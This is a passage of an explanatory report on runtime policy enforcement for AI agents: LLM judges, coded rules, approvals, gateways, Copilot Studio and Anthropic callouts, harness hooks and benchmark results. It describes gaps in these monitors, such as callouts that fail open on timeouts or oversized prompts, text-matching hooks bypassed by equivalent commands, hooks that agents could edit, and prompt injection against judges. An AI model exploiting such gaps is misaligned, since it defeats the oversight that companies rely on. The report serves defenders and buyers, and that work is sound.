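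Such a judge works from what the agent has written and done. Vendors often say it evaluates the agent's "intent", but it has no direct access to any such thing. He and colleagues describe several versions in their market report. Apono's product requires an agent to declare what it is about to do, and grants credentials for that operation only. Cyata, which Check Point bought, has the agent justify each use of a tool and assesses the justification before the call proceeds. Keycard's product considers the agent's explanation together with the calls it has made so far in the session, so it may decide differently on a request for one more customer record after a long series of similar requests.

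These explanations come from the model whose behaviour is in doubt. If the shop's agent mistakes a line in a forged receipt for a manager's approval, it will probably give that approval as its reason for the refund. He et al. report that Apono acknowledges a related problem with its intent analyser, which is itself an agent and has some of the unpredictability it is supposed to control.

An enforcement layer can compare an agent's actions with a baseline of its normal behaviour, without asking the agent anything. The product records how often the agent normally calls each tool, how much data it moves and in what order it works, then flags departures from that pattern. For example, an agent that usually opens ten files and suddenly opens thousands is worth investigating. But a product recall would also push refunds far above normal for legitimate reasons, and a thief who takes one ordinary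 refund a day might never be flagged. A new agent also has no baseline to compare against.

Sistla and colleagues tested a judge on recorded runs of coding agents. The judge was an open-source version of Auto Mode, the feature of Anthropic's Claude Code that reviews commands before they run. With its standard instructions, it caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs, often because it objected to file edits that the task had explicitly allowed. When the researchers gave it their written policy, it wrongly blocked only 3.5% of the harmless runs but caught 89.2% of the attacks, partly because it was inconsistent about requests to addresses that the policy didn't allow.

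The judge could also give different verdicts on the same borderline run, because language models usually generate words partly at random. But the comparison favours Tether, the researchers' own monitor, because they used only runs whose actions it could model. Tether caught every attack in those runs.

False alarms matter more than these percentages suggest, because attacks are rare. Let *p* be the share of runs that involve an attack, *c* the share of attacks the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless runs it wrongly blocks. The share of blocked runs that are real attacks is then

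*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and 10 of them involve an attack. At the rates Auto Mode achieved with the written policy, it would stop about 9 attacks and 350 harmless runs, so only one block in 40 would be justified. If a person spent two minutes reviewing each blocked run, the harmless ones would take nearly 12 hours a day.

Fixed rules also block harmless runs. Tether wrongly blocked 4.7% of them, more than the judge did once it had the written policy. However, when a fixed rule gives a wrong verdict, a developer can find the cause, such as a missing label or a badly drawn exception, and the correction works every time that case comes up. When a judge gives a wrong verdict, a developer can reword its instructions, but it may still fail on a similar case.

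Some vendors leave judges out of their products, partly because fixed rules give repeatable answers. A bank that has to explain to an auditor why it blocked a payment in March can rerun the rule on the recorded facts and get the same result. A judge may also read text that an attacker wrote, so prompt injection can work on it as it does on the agent. He and colleagues, who prepared their report in partnership with 15 vendors, consider it reasonable to leave judges out, particularly when the customer has only recently begun to use agents. Without a judge, however, the product will miss harmful actions that can be recognized only by reading the text.

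A compromise is to let a model establish facts and let fixed rules make the decision. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to answer multiple-choice questions on a form, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Ordinary code then applies the policy to the completed form. The model can still answer wrongly, but text hidden in an email can't make the code grant an exception to the policy.

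FORGE can use a model in a similar way. In one example, a manager's agent asks an employee's personal assistant whether the employee, Alex, is free this week. The assistant drafts a reply that mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with his parents and stress over a failed client pitch. The policy forbids telling other people why Alex is unavailable. A language model finds reasons in the draft, so the monitor blocks the reply and tells the assistant to state only the times. The second draft gives the days when Alex is busy and his opening on Friday afternoon. If a cleverly worded draft got past the model, though, his manager would learn about Alex's medical appointments. The researchers leave open how often that would happen under attack.

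### Explaining a denial and asking a person

A monitor that detects a violation can do more than block the call. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system from Google, tests four responses. The monitor can end the whole task. It can block one action and let the agent continue with the rest of its plan, so a support agent blocked from issuing a refund could still correct the customer's address. It can stop the tool and return nothing, which leaves the agent to work out what to do next. Or it can send the agent the policy it violated and prompt it for a new plan.

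The last option works well when the agent has made a mistake. In one of FORGE's examples, a coding agent adds a search page to a website and tries to publish the code. The policy requires a security scan after every edit, so the monitor blocks the attempt and names the missing scan. The agent runs the scan, which finds a flaw that would let an attacker send commands to the site's database. The agent fixes the flaw, scans again and publishes. But a manipulated agent can also learn from a detailed explanation which limit to avoid, so a sound policy has to work even against an attacker who has read it.

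For an action that is risky but sometimes right, the monitor can hold the call and ask a person to approve it. Frequent requests can cause the fatigue that Gartner warned about. AWS accepts that human review will always have a role, but argues that relying on it as the main control also gives up much of the agent's autonomy. Vendors therefore try to ask less often. According to He and colleagues, Apono's product lets low-risk operations proceed and pauses for a person only when the agent requests privileges that could do serious damage. Keycard is designing its system to learn which requests people usually approve, show them only the ones that need thought, and eventually propose rules that approve the rest automatically. This could cut the number of requests considerably, but if tired reviewers have been clicking "approve" without reading, it could also turn that habit into permanent policy.

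Approval is also only as good as the information the person receives. Grigorev approved a command that didn't list what it would delete.

The policy then has to specify exactly what the person approved. In AWS's example, an agent may sell shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock and the same number of shares within the past hour. That prevents the agent from using an approval for 100 shares to sell 1,000. But as written, the rule doesn't use up the approval, so the agent could sell 100 shares several times within the hour. AWS has a separate pattern for approvals that work only once. It also warns that one person could supply both approvals under a rule that requires two, because the rule counts events rather than people.

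FORGE's test policies for customer service show the same problem. The airline policy accepts a customer's confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation and doesn't tie it to a particular reservation, so a "yes" to one change could count as approval for another. The retail policy is stricter and accepts an earlier confirmation only if the agent's proposal matched the action and concerned the same order.

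### From written rules to code

Most companies write their rules in ordinary prose, in staff handbooks or in the agent's instructions, and somebody has to turn them into code. Language models now do much of this work. In AWS's product, an administrator describes in plain English which tools an agent may use and when, and a model drafts the Cedar policy. The system checks that the draft refers to real tools and arguments. It then runs the analysis that finds rules that can never apply or that allow everything, and uses any errors to correct the draft.

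Miculicich and colleagues' system first asks the user about anything ambiguous in the request. A model then writes the policy as a program, along with conditions that the program must satisfy, and the system tests the program on generated cases. Finally, a verification tool tries to prove {*C*pre} *p* {*C*post}, which means that if the conditions *C*pre hold before the program *p* runs, the conditions *C*post hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the system sends the error back to the model, which tries again.

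The proof shows that the program meets the formal conditions, but a language model wrote those conditions from the same English request. If the model interprets "large orders" as 5 items or more and the company meant 50, the program and its conditions can both contain the mistake, and the proof will still succeed. The clarifying questions are meant to prevent this, but when no user is available to answer them, the system chooses the most plausible reading. It also uses a language model at runtime to extract the program's inputs from the agent's data, so a verified program can still receive incorrect inputs.

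Zhang and colleagues check the whole policy for gaps before deployment. A solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a formula) looks for any combination of facts that the policy would allow but a stated security requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model revises the policy. An administrator reviews the rules before they take effect. The solver can only test requirements that somebody has stated.

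*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* lists three possible errors in translating a written policy into formal rules: omitting a clause, adding a rule that the original doesn't support, and misstating a condition. The researchers check that every written requirement has at least one formal rule, and that every formal rule has a basis in the text. The written version of their own airline policy requires agents to make one tool call at a time, but the formal version omits this requirement. With the monitor running, 34.0% of the turns in which agents used tools contained more than one call, compared with 34.5% without it.

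The target language can also be too limited to express the rule. A stateless language, for example, can't by itself require the agent to verify a customer's identity before issuing a refund. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which translates agents' instructions into formal policies, notes this limitation and leaves rules about sequence and memory to future work.

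Writing a policy takes several attempts, even for researchers with good tools. Sistla and colleagues had a language model propose a policy, ran it on recorded tasks and revised whatever blocked too much, ending up with 24 rules and numerous exceptions. The recorded tasks came from the same benchmarks they used to report their results, so a company's first policy would probably raise more false alarms than theirs did. They note that the security community took around five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, a security system for the Linux operating system.

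A company can test a policy before enforcing it. In AWS's log-only mode, the engine records what it would have decided and blocks nothing. From a few weeks of logs, the company should be able to identify most of the legitimate work that the policy would have stopped. It is much less likely to find the harmful actions that the policy would have allowed, because few attacks will happen in that time.

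## Where does the check sit, and who controls that position?

A policy can only stop tool calls that reach the software enforcing it. An outside vendor therefore has to get its software, or at least its verdict, between the model's request and the action. Vendors use four positions: a gateway between the agent and its tools, a callout from the agent platform, a hook in the harness, and software on the machine where the agent runs. A callout is a request for a verdict that the platform sends to an outside service before carrying out a tool call. A hook is a point where the harness runs code supplied by someone else.

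| Position | What it can inspect | What it can stop | Who installs it | Whose permission a vendor needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Calls and results that pass through it | Those calls, which it can also change or delay | The customer, by redirecting the agent's traffic | The customer's, and the platform's if it hosts the agent |
| Callout | Whatever the platform sends | Calls the platform asks about | The customer's administrator, in the platform's settings | The customer's and the platform's |
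| Harness hook | The tool's name, its arguments and the session | Calls that the harness makes | A developer or administrator, in the harness's settings | The customer's, as long as the harness's maker supports hooks |
| Software on the machine | Files, programs and network connections | Operations on that machine | The customer's IT department | The customer's |

### Gateways

AWS enforces its $1,000 refund rule at a gateway it runs, but an independent vendor can run one too. The customer replaces the refund tool's address in the agent's settings with the gateway's address, and the gateway passes approved calls on to the real tool. MCP's common format lets the vendor read the calls without help from the model's maker. The vendor also decides how its gateway responds, so the gateway can keep a running total of refunds, lower an amount, or hold a call for a manager to review for as long as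 the agent will wait.

However, a gateway often lacks context. According to *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a study of where runtime controls sit, a gateway can inspect the content of the requests that pass through it and the details sent with them. For a refund, it can inspect the order number and the $199, but not the customer's complaint or the forged receipt unless the agent also fetched those through the gateway. This is enough to enforce a spending limit, but not to judge whether the customer asked for a refund.

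The customer has to route its agents' traffic through the gateway. Each team that runs an agent must change the agent's tool addresses to point to the gateway, and the company should block the agent's other outgoing connections so that it can't contact a tool directly. A company with three agents might manage this in a week, but it is much harder when office staff have built hundreds of agents and nobody has a full list. If an agent runs on a platform's servers, the customer can redirect only the calls that the platform allows. Claude's web search, for example, doesn't pass through a customer's gateway.

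A crashed gateway normally fails closed, meaning it blocks any action it can't check, because the calls have no other way to reach the tools. This is safe, but an outage at the vendor then stops every agent behind the gateway.

### Copilot Studio's callout

Agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio run in Microsoft's cloud, where a vendor can't install its own software beside them. Instead, Microsoft's system calls the vendor's. Customers can connect Microsoft Defender (Microsoft's own security product), another company's product, or a system they built themselves. Microsoft calls this arrangement "bring your own protection". It opened a public preview on 4 September 2025 and scheduled general availability for June 2026.

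Microsoft places the check just before a tool call because that is where an agent can start to do damage. Microsoft (2026) compares an agent's ability to call tools to the ability to run code. The check applies to agents in which a model chooses the tools, but not to older ones that follow a fixed script.

Microsoft's guide for developers works through an example. A user asks an agent to email a customer. The agent asks which one, and the user answers that it is John Doe. A tool looks up his address, and the agent then proposes to send the email. Before the email tool runs, Copilot Studio sends the outside provider:

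- the recent conversation, including the user's answer;
- the outputs of earlier tools, in this case John Doe's address;
- the agent's stated reason for choosing the tool, which is "User wants to notify customer";
- a description of the email tool and the proposed inputs, which are John Doe's address in the "to" field and a stranger's address in the blind-copy field;
- identifiers for the agent, the user and the conversation.

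The provider replies that Copilot Studio should block the call because of a noncompliant address in the blind-copy field.

The stranger's address in Microsoft's example is easy to catch because it begins with "hacker", but a more plausible one would be harder. A rule against emailing anybody outside the company would stop it, but would also stop the legitimate email, because John Doe is a customer. A better rule, like FORGE's, would check where each address came from. John Doe's came from the customer lookup, whereas the stranger's appears nowhere in the conversation or the earlier outputs. If the agent had picked up the stranger's address from a document, it would appear in the earlier outputs too, so the provider would also have to know which outputs to trust. The agent's stated reason hardly helps, because it is true but leaves out the blind copy.

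According to Microsoft's instructions, the customer's administrators set up the callout. They register an application in Entra, Microsoft's identity system, then enter the provider's address in the settings for an environment, a group of agents and data that they manage together. The people who built the agents don't have to change anything. A vendor apparently needs no separate approval from Microsoft, because the specification is public and customers can connect their own systems.

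### One second to answer

The provider has one second to reply, including network travel time, and can only allow or block the call. When it blocks, the agent stops and tells the user that their message was blocked. The provider can't remove the blind copy and let the rest of the email through, so John Doe gets no email even though the user's request was legitimate. It also can't hold the call for a manager's approval, because a manager is unlikely to answer within a second.

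If no answer arrives in time, the callout fails open by default, so the action goes ahead unchecked. Administrators can apparently change this, although Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent. Microsoft treats silence as "allow" in its developer guide and mentions no alternative there. Its administrator instructions describe a setting for errors and late answers, with "Allow the agent to respond" as the default and "Block the query" as the other option. But according to a note further down the same page, the tool will run if no decision arrives within a second. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the documentation for its integration, describes both options and applies them to late answers, so the conflicting statements are probably left over from an earlier version. A customer who needs the callout to fail closed should test it, for instance with a dummy provider that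 waits two seconds before replying.

Both settings have drawbacks. Suppose a company's agents make 50,000 tool calls a day and the provider responds too late to one call in a thousand. If the callout fails open, 50 calls a day go unchecked; if it fails closed, those calls are blocked, even though nearly all of them are legitimate. During an hour's outage, the company would have to choose between letting its agents run without an outside check and leaving them unable to use their tools.

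A late verdict can also leave the provider with an inaccurate record of what the agent has done. Suppose the provider enforces the $500 refund limit on an agent that has already refunded $398. The agent proposes another $199, and the provider decides to block it but takes 1.1 seconds to respond. Under the default setting, the refund has already gone ahead, so the real total is $597 but the provider still has $398 on record. If the agent then proposes a $100 refund, the provider calculates a total of $498 and allows it. To avoid this, the provider has to check the earlier outputs sent with the next request for the completed refund and correct its total, because Microsoft contacts it only before a tool runs.

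### What vendors do with the data

Microsoft sends the same data to every provider, and customers can't leave parts out. Microsoft warns that a provider may store or process the data outside the customer's region, and advises companies to enable the feature only if they are comfortable with what it shares.

Vendors use this data very differently. CrowdStrike logs the user's latest message and the conversation history but analyses only the tool's name and proposed inputs. It points out that the user's prompt has already reached the model by the time the callout happens. This is a good reason not to rely on the callout to filter prompts, but the conversation could still help a provider judge the tool call. In the email example, CrowdStrike's product could apply a rule to the blind-copy address, but it couldn't check whether the address came from the user or the customer lookup.

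The callout also changes what some of CrowdStrike's rules do. A rule can normally remove sensitive text and let the rest through. Copilot Studio accepts only "allow" or "block", so in this integration such a rule reports the problem and allows the whole request. If a company reuses a policy written for another product, a rule meant to remove card numbers could let them through. CrowdStrike also doesn't check the tools' results, because Microsoft doesn't contact it after a tool has run.

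Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, uses the same callout but describes a broader analysis of the prompt, the conversation, earlier outputs and the agent's reasoning. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* describes a third approach, which checks users' prompts for malicious intent. A buyer who hears that a product "integrates with Copilot Studio" therefore learns little about what it checks. A reasonable test would be Microsoft's email example with an ordinary-looking address in the blind-copy field.

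### Anthropic's callout

Anthropic launched a similar callout, called inference hooks, on 5 August 2026. It is a request from Anthropic's servers to an outside service, not a hook in the harness as the name suggests. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* that it works with products from Netskope, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint and Zscaler, or with a server the customer builds.

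Anthropic gives the provider more time than Microsoft does, with a default limit of five seconds and a maximum of ten, according to *Configure Inference hooks*. The callout fails open unless an administrator chooses otherwise, and it too accepts only "allow" or "deny".

The two companies also send different information. Anthropic sends the conversation, including tool calls and their results. It leaves out the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the tool definitions and Claude's hidden reasoning, according to its *Develop an Inference hooks integration*. Microsoft sends the tool's definition and the agent's stated reason for calling it. A vendor that supports both callouts therefore can't simply run the same checks on each.

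Vendors could not use an earlier version of Anthropic's interface to block a tool call, such as a refund or an email, however good their products were. They could give a verdict only before the model processed a request, so they could inspect a tool's result before Claude read it, but by then the tool had run. Anthropic has since added an optional check before tool calls take effect, described in its *Inference hooks*. A single verdict covers all the tool calls in one response, so a vendor can't approve a customer lookup and deny an email that Claude proposed alongside it.

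Under the fail-open setting, a small configuration mistake can also let prompts skip the check. Anthropic sends transcripts of up to 10 megabytes, but nginx, a common web server, accepts only 1 megabyte by default. Anthropic warns that a transcript the server rejects counts as a failure, so under this setting an oversized prompt would reach the model without inspection. A user might be able to avoid the check just by pasting in a very long document.

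If a provider keeps failing, Anthropic stops contacting it and applies the customer's failure setting to every request the provider would have inspected. Anthropic starts testing for recovery ten minutes later, although an administrator can turn the checks back on sooner. A customer that fails open could therefore go at least ten minutes without checks, and the activity log doesn't list the individual requests that went uninspected during that time.

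The callout is available only to enterprise customers using Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code and the Claude chat app. A shop that built its refund agent on Anthropic's API, or that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, can't use the callout and would have to put the check somewhere else.

### Hooks in the harness

A harness hook can inspect a tool call's name, arguments and session. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes a hook in Claude Code that runs before each tool call and can block it. The hook can run a short script on the developer's computer or call a service on a vendor's server. In Anthropic's example, a script denies any command that contains "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it. The script only compares text, so another command with the same effect would get through, as in Grigorev's second-hand story about Codex.

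According to GitHub's *Pre-tool use hook*, developers who build agents with its Copilot kit can use a hook to change a call's arguments or give the model more context, as well as to allow or block the call.

Copilot Studio now has hooks as well as the callout for agents that use GitHub Copilot's harness. Microsoft released the hooks in preview at the end of September 2026. Before a tool call, Copilot Studio runs a workflow built by the customer, which can deny the call or rewrite its arguments (Gomez 2026, *Copilot Studio*). In the blind-copy example, the workflow could delete the stranger's address and let the email go to John Doe. When the workflow denies a call, its explanation goes back to the model. Gomez suggests a hook that blocks emails to outsiders and tells the agent to offer a draft that the user can send from Outlook.

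These hooks also fail open. If the workflow crashes, times out or returns something unreadable, the agent continues as though the hook had returned nothing. Gomez notes that Microsoft advises customers not to rely on a hook alone to enforce a business-critical rule. A company could use a hook to correct routine mistakes and enforce mandatory rules either in the tool itself or in the callout, set to block if no response arrives.

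Whoever installs a hook can often remove it. In Copilot Studio, the person who builds an agent adds the hook to that agent, whereas an administrator can connect the callout for a whole environment. For coding agents, GitHub's *Using hooks with Copilot CLI for predictable, policy-compliant execution* tells teams to commit the hook configuration file and scripts to their shared repository. This makes the check easy to distribute, but a developer may be able to delete it from their own copy, and the agent may have permission to edit the files. Companies that want firmer control need settings that developers can't override. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes managed policies for Claude Code, alongside settings that each developer can customise.

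Hooks are a relatively easy entry point for a vendor. GitGuardian, which sells tools that detect exposed passwords and keys, uses hooks in Claude Code, Cursor and Codex to block these secrets before the agent can use them. *AI Hooks for Claude Code, Cursor, and Codex* (McDaniel, 2026) presents hooks as a way to enforce fixed rules on assistants that prompts can only guide. GitGuardian needs the customer to install its software and each harness to keep supporting hooks. It also has to keep up with changes to three companies' interfaces, and another popular coding agent would add to that work.

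### Software on the machine

A vendor can also install software on the laptop or server where the agent runs. At its deepest, this software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs go through to open files, start other programs and connect to the network. It can stop an operation without the cooperation of the company that made the agent, even if the agent's harness has no hooks.

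According to Toyoda and colleagues, the kernel's records include file names, network destinations and the programs involved, but not the tool that the agent called or the session it was working in. They also include activity from programs unrelated to the agent. If the shop's refund agent ran on a server with kernel-level software, the records would show a connection to the payment system but not that the agent had asked for $199, so the software couldn't enforce the $500 limit. On Grigorev's laptop, the software could have blocked Terraform from starting, but it would have had trouble distinguishing a command that created a new server from one that deleted his database.

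The customer's IT department has to install the software, and can do so only on machines the customer controls, which excludes the Microsoft servers that run a Copilot Studio agent. Security companies such as CrowdStrike have an advantage because they already have software on many customers' laptops, whereas a startup has to persuade the IT department to add another program and keep it updated.

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that a check covers only the actions that pass through the point where it sits, and that no single position provides both broad coverage and detailed information about what the agent is doing.

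### Working on a competitor's terms

The callout lets vendors reach customers quickly, because nobody has to redirect traffic and one administrator can connect every eligible agent in an environment, including agents whose makers have never heard of the vendor. But however good its product is, the vendor must accept Microsoft's decisions about what data it gets, how long it has to answer and which answers it may give.

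Microsoft also competes with the vendors that use its callout. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* explains how to connect Defender through the same settings. The form takes one provider's address per environment, so a customer who connects an outside vendor apparently can't also connect Defender there. Defender goes through the same setup as outside products, which is some evidence that Microsoft doesn't favour its own product at this point, but outside vendors can't control whether that continues.

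Palo Alto Networks describes its product for Copilot Studio as an independent security layer, but it depends on Microsoft to request its verdicts and act on them.

Platforms do change their terms. Microsoft told customers of Agent 365, its product for managing agents, that their existing blocking rules would stop working on 1 July 2026 until they recreated them in a new system. This affected Microsoft's own security tools rather than outside vendors, but it shows that a platform can switch off working protections on a date it chooses. Microsoft describes all versions of the callout itself to date as compatible with one another, and asks vendors to accept new version numbers and unfamiliar fields without failing. But Anthropic warned during its beta that field names and the request format might change.

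A vendor that runs its own gateway avoids most of these restrictions. It can take three seconds to decide a difficult case, keep its own record of completed refunds, remove a blind copy from an email or wait for a manager's approval. But it needs customers to send all their agents' traffic through the gateway, including new ones. If a team connects a new agent directly to the payment system, the gateway can't check that agent's actions, and the vendor may not find out.

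Even gateway vendors may need a platform's callout to reach agents that the platform hosts. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, also offers it as a provider for Anthropic's inference hooks. The gateway must then meet Anthropic's conditions, which include having a public address and answering within a time limit that can be set no higher than ten seconds. TrueFoundry advises customers to base the limit on their slowest checks rather than the average, because a check that usually takes one second but sometimes takes six would at times exceed the five-second default. For agents whose traffic goes directly through its gateway, TrueFoundry and its customers can choose their own limit.

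## Does enforcement work, and what does it cost?

In published tests, monitors that apply coded rules have stopped nearly all the actions their rules forbid, and the best-documented one usually decides in under a millisecond. Blocking legitimate work by mistake is a bigger problem than this delay. The loss of legitimate work was severe in some tests, but in others agents completed more tasks with a monitor than without one. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who tested their own systems, and independent results for commercial products are scarce.

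### Attacks on an office assistant

The most detailed results are for FORGE and come from its developers' paper, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material it reads. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They tested each setup in five rounds, each with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 runs under attack.

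AgentDojo has a simple built-in defence, which repeats the user's original request to the model after each batch of tool results. With this defence alone, 14.1% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers then added one of three others:

- A tool filter has a language model pick the tools that the user's request needs, and the agent can use only those.
- FORGE's data-origin policy checks where values such as email addresses came from, and also whether the user asked for this kind of action.
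- A stricter information-flow policy blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted material.

| Added to the built-in defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Users' tasks completed under attack | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.93 s |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 6.40 s |
| Data-origin policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.70 s |
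| Information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.18 s |

The data-origin policy almost eliminated successful attacks, but agents completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks. If one run in a thousand involves an attack, then in 100,000 runs the policy would prevent about 13 successful attacks and leave about 21,000 more ordinary tasks unfinished. The tool filter would prevent 11 and leave about 10,000 more unfinished. A company might accept this trade-off for an agent that can move large sums, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

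Agents rarely completed a task in these tests after the monitor refused an action. Under the data-origin policy, the monitor refused at least one action in 151 of the 485 ordinary runs, and the agent completed the task in 36 of those. Under the information-flow policy, the agent completed the task in 10 of the 287 runs with a refusal.

The 0.9% figure overstates the harm that got through. AgentDojo counted 43 successful attacks out of 4,745, but in 33 of them the monitor blocked every harmful call and the benchmark still counted the attempt. In the other ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply to the user. FORGE couldn't stop this because it checks only tool calls, and the agent hadn't made one.

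Newer models also resist ordinary prompt injection much better than GPT-4o did. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo only 0.2% of the time with no added defence. A company using a recent model would therefore gain little from FORGE against these attacks. However, a newer attack, which plants misleading data instead of instructions, succeeded 49.1% of the time. The detector Llama Prompt Guard 2 recognised none of the 108 planted items, and adding it made no real difference to the success rate (50.0%). FORGE's data-origin rules might do better, since they don't depend on recognising an attack, but its developers tested it on AgentDojo only against planted instructions.

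### How a block can help an agent finish

Enforcement looks much better on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers contact an airline or a shop and the agent must follow a written company policy. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids. For example, the airline's software will cancel a non-refundable booking if the agent tells it to, and the agent then fails the task because the final database is wrong. If a monitor blocks the cancellation and explains why, the booking stays in place and the agent can correctly refuse the request.

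FORGE's developers tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, four times each, with and without the monitor. With it, the three models' average success rate on a single attempt rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5% and Claude from 78.5% to 86.0%, but Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

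The monitor probably didn't cause Gemini's decline. It blocked Gemini on only two of the 50 airline tasks, and Gemini's success on those two rose. The decline came from the other 48, where the monitor blocked nothing. Across all three models, success rose from 38.6% to 69.7% on the airline tasks where the monitor blocked something, and stayed at 84.8% on the rest. This is good evidence that the blocks, together with the explanations, produced the improvement.

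Much simpler checks can have a similar effect. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes four short programs that read the airline's database before each change and reject changes that break a rule. With GPT-4o mini, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent got right in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, although the researchers didn't repeat that test.

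Nearly all of the gain came from one check, which tests whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. It blocked 161 cancellations in the researchers' audit, all correctly. What the customer says can't change its result, because it relies on the database. On a task where the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation, agents with the checks succeeded 16 times out of 16, and agents without them at most once. The check on baggage changes, however, made 42 blocks, and 40 of them stopped legitimate changes.

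In the retail half of the benchmark, Reddy and colleagues found no benefit from enforcement. The success rate went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The shop's own software already rejects most forbidden changes, so the added checks mainly duplicated that work.

### Why some checks made no difference

A November study on the same benchmark, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), seems to contradict these results. Im ran 2,160 conversations with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Without checks, the agents made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. Adding checks produced no statistically significant reduction. For GPT-4.1 in retail, 17 conversations that had gone right without checks went wrong with them, and only 4 improved, though this could be chance given how many comparisons Im made.

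The two studies tested very different checks. Reddy and colleagues' programs looked up the facts in the database. Im's verifier was a small language model that read at most the last 20 messages of a conversation, and only the first 800 characters of each. In one retail conversation, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so the verifier never received it and rejected a legitimate change five times because nothing confirmed the status. Im tested three versions of the checks, and only one could block a change. Another only recorded its objection, and the third asked the agent to revise its proposal but eventually let the last draft through.

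Im's study is also fairly small, with three runs per task in each comparison. With GPT-4.1 mini on the airline tasks, 11 forbidden changes occurred only without checks and 4 only with them. That is consistent with the checks helping, but there are too few cases to tell. Im's results are therefore weak evidence against enforcement in general, but they do show how a plausible design can fail. A vendor that shortens conversations to save time or money could easily make the same mistake.

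*Think Before You Act* (October 2026) compared coded checks with a model-based judge. With GPT-4.1 as the agent and one attempt at each airline task, the success rate was 50% without checks, 57.1% with the judge, 68% with the coded checks and 72% with both. The last two figures differ by only two tasks. The share of airline tasks solved in all three runs rose for four of six agent models and fell for the other two.

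*Think Before You Act* also tested whether agents benefit simply from a second chance, by sending every proposed change back once, whether or not anything was wrong with it. This didn't help GPT-4.1, but it helped the open model gpt-oss-120b as much as the full system did. Some of the improvement in studies like these may therefore come from making the agent reconsider, which a company could do without buying a policy engine. That wouldn't guarantee compliance, but neither does the paper's full system, which lets the agent's next proposal through unchecked after two revisions.

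Coded rules can also be too strict. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns a company's policy into code. With GPT-5.4 on the airline tasks, ToolGuard raised success on requests the agent should refuse from 86.5% to 96.9%. But success on requests for permitted changes fell from 43.3% to 21.2%, and overall success fell from 64.0% to 57.5%. A test that included only forbidden requests would not have shown these declines. Their own system, in which a language model guides the agent through the required steps, improved success on both kinds of request.

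Enforcement seems to help agents finish their work when they often attempt forbidden changes, the underlying software would accept those changes, and the check has access to the relevant facts. An agent that rarely breaks the rules gains less, and false alarms can easily outweigh the benefit.

### Delay and running costs

Coded rules add very little delay. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's program. An average airline conversation in the same tests took over a minute. An outside vendor's product would add the time for a request to travel to its servers and back.

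The time an agent spends after a block matters more, because the agent has to read the explanation, plan again and often call more tools. Even so, the average airline conversation lengthened only from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds, and model fees rose from 25.7 to 26.6 cents. Retail conversations took almost exactly as long as before. On AgentDojo, the data-origin policy raised the median running time by about 6% but the average by 30%, which suggests that a minority of runs took much longer.

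FORGE's developers also tested a system of five agents that research drug side effects and need approval before they query a US government database. In 15 trials without the monitor, the agents made 40 unapproved queries, but with it they made none. They reached the right answer in every trial, with or without the monitor. With it, the average trial took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4 and cost 7.1 cents instead of 5.9, because the agents had to go back for approval after each blocked query.

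A model-based judge can cost much more. The verifier in Kang and colleagues' system, which runs on GPT-5.4 and follows the whole conversation, costs about 40 cents per conversation, or about $4,000 a day for a company with 10,000 customer conversations a day. *Think Before You Act* used a cheaper judge, a smaller model that answers fixed questions without writing any text, at an estimated cost of under a fifth of a cent per task. GPT-4.1 cost about two cents per task in the same role and did no better.

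### False alarms

Straiker's *Top 7 AI runtime security platforms*, a guide from a company that sells such a product, suggests limits of about 300 milliseconds for delay and 1% for false alarms. These are the vendor's own yardsticks. The second sounds strict, but an agent may go through many checks in a single task. If a product wrongly blocks a share *f* of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm over *n* steps is

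1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the false-alarm rate is 1% per step and errors are independent, about 18% of 20-step tasks will have at least one false alarm. In practice errors tend to cluster in certain kinds of task, so the share would probably be lower. A company should still ask whether a vendor's rate is per step, per task or per message.

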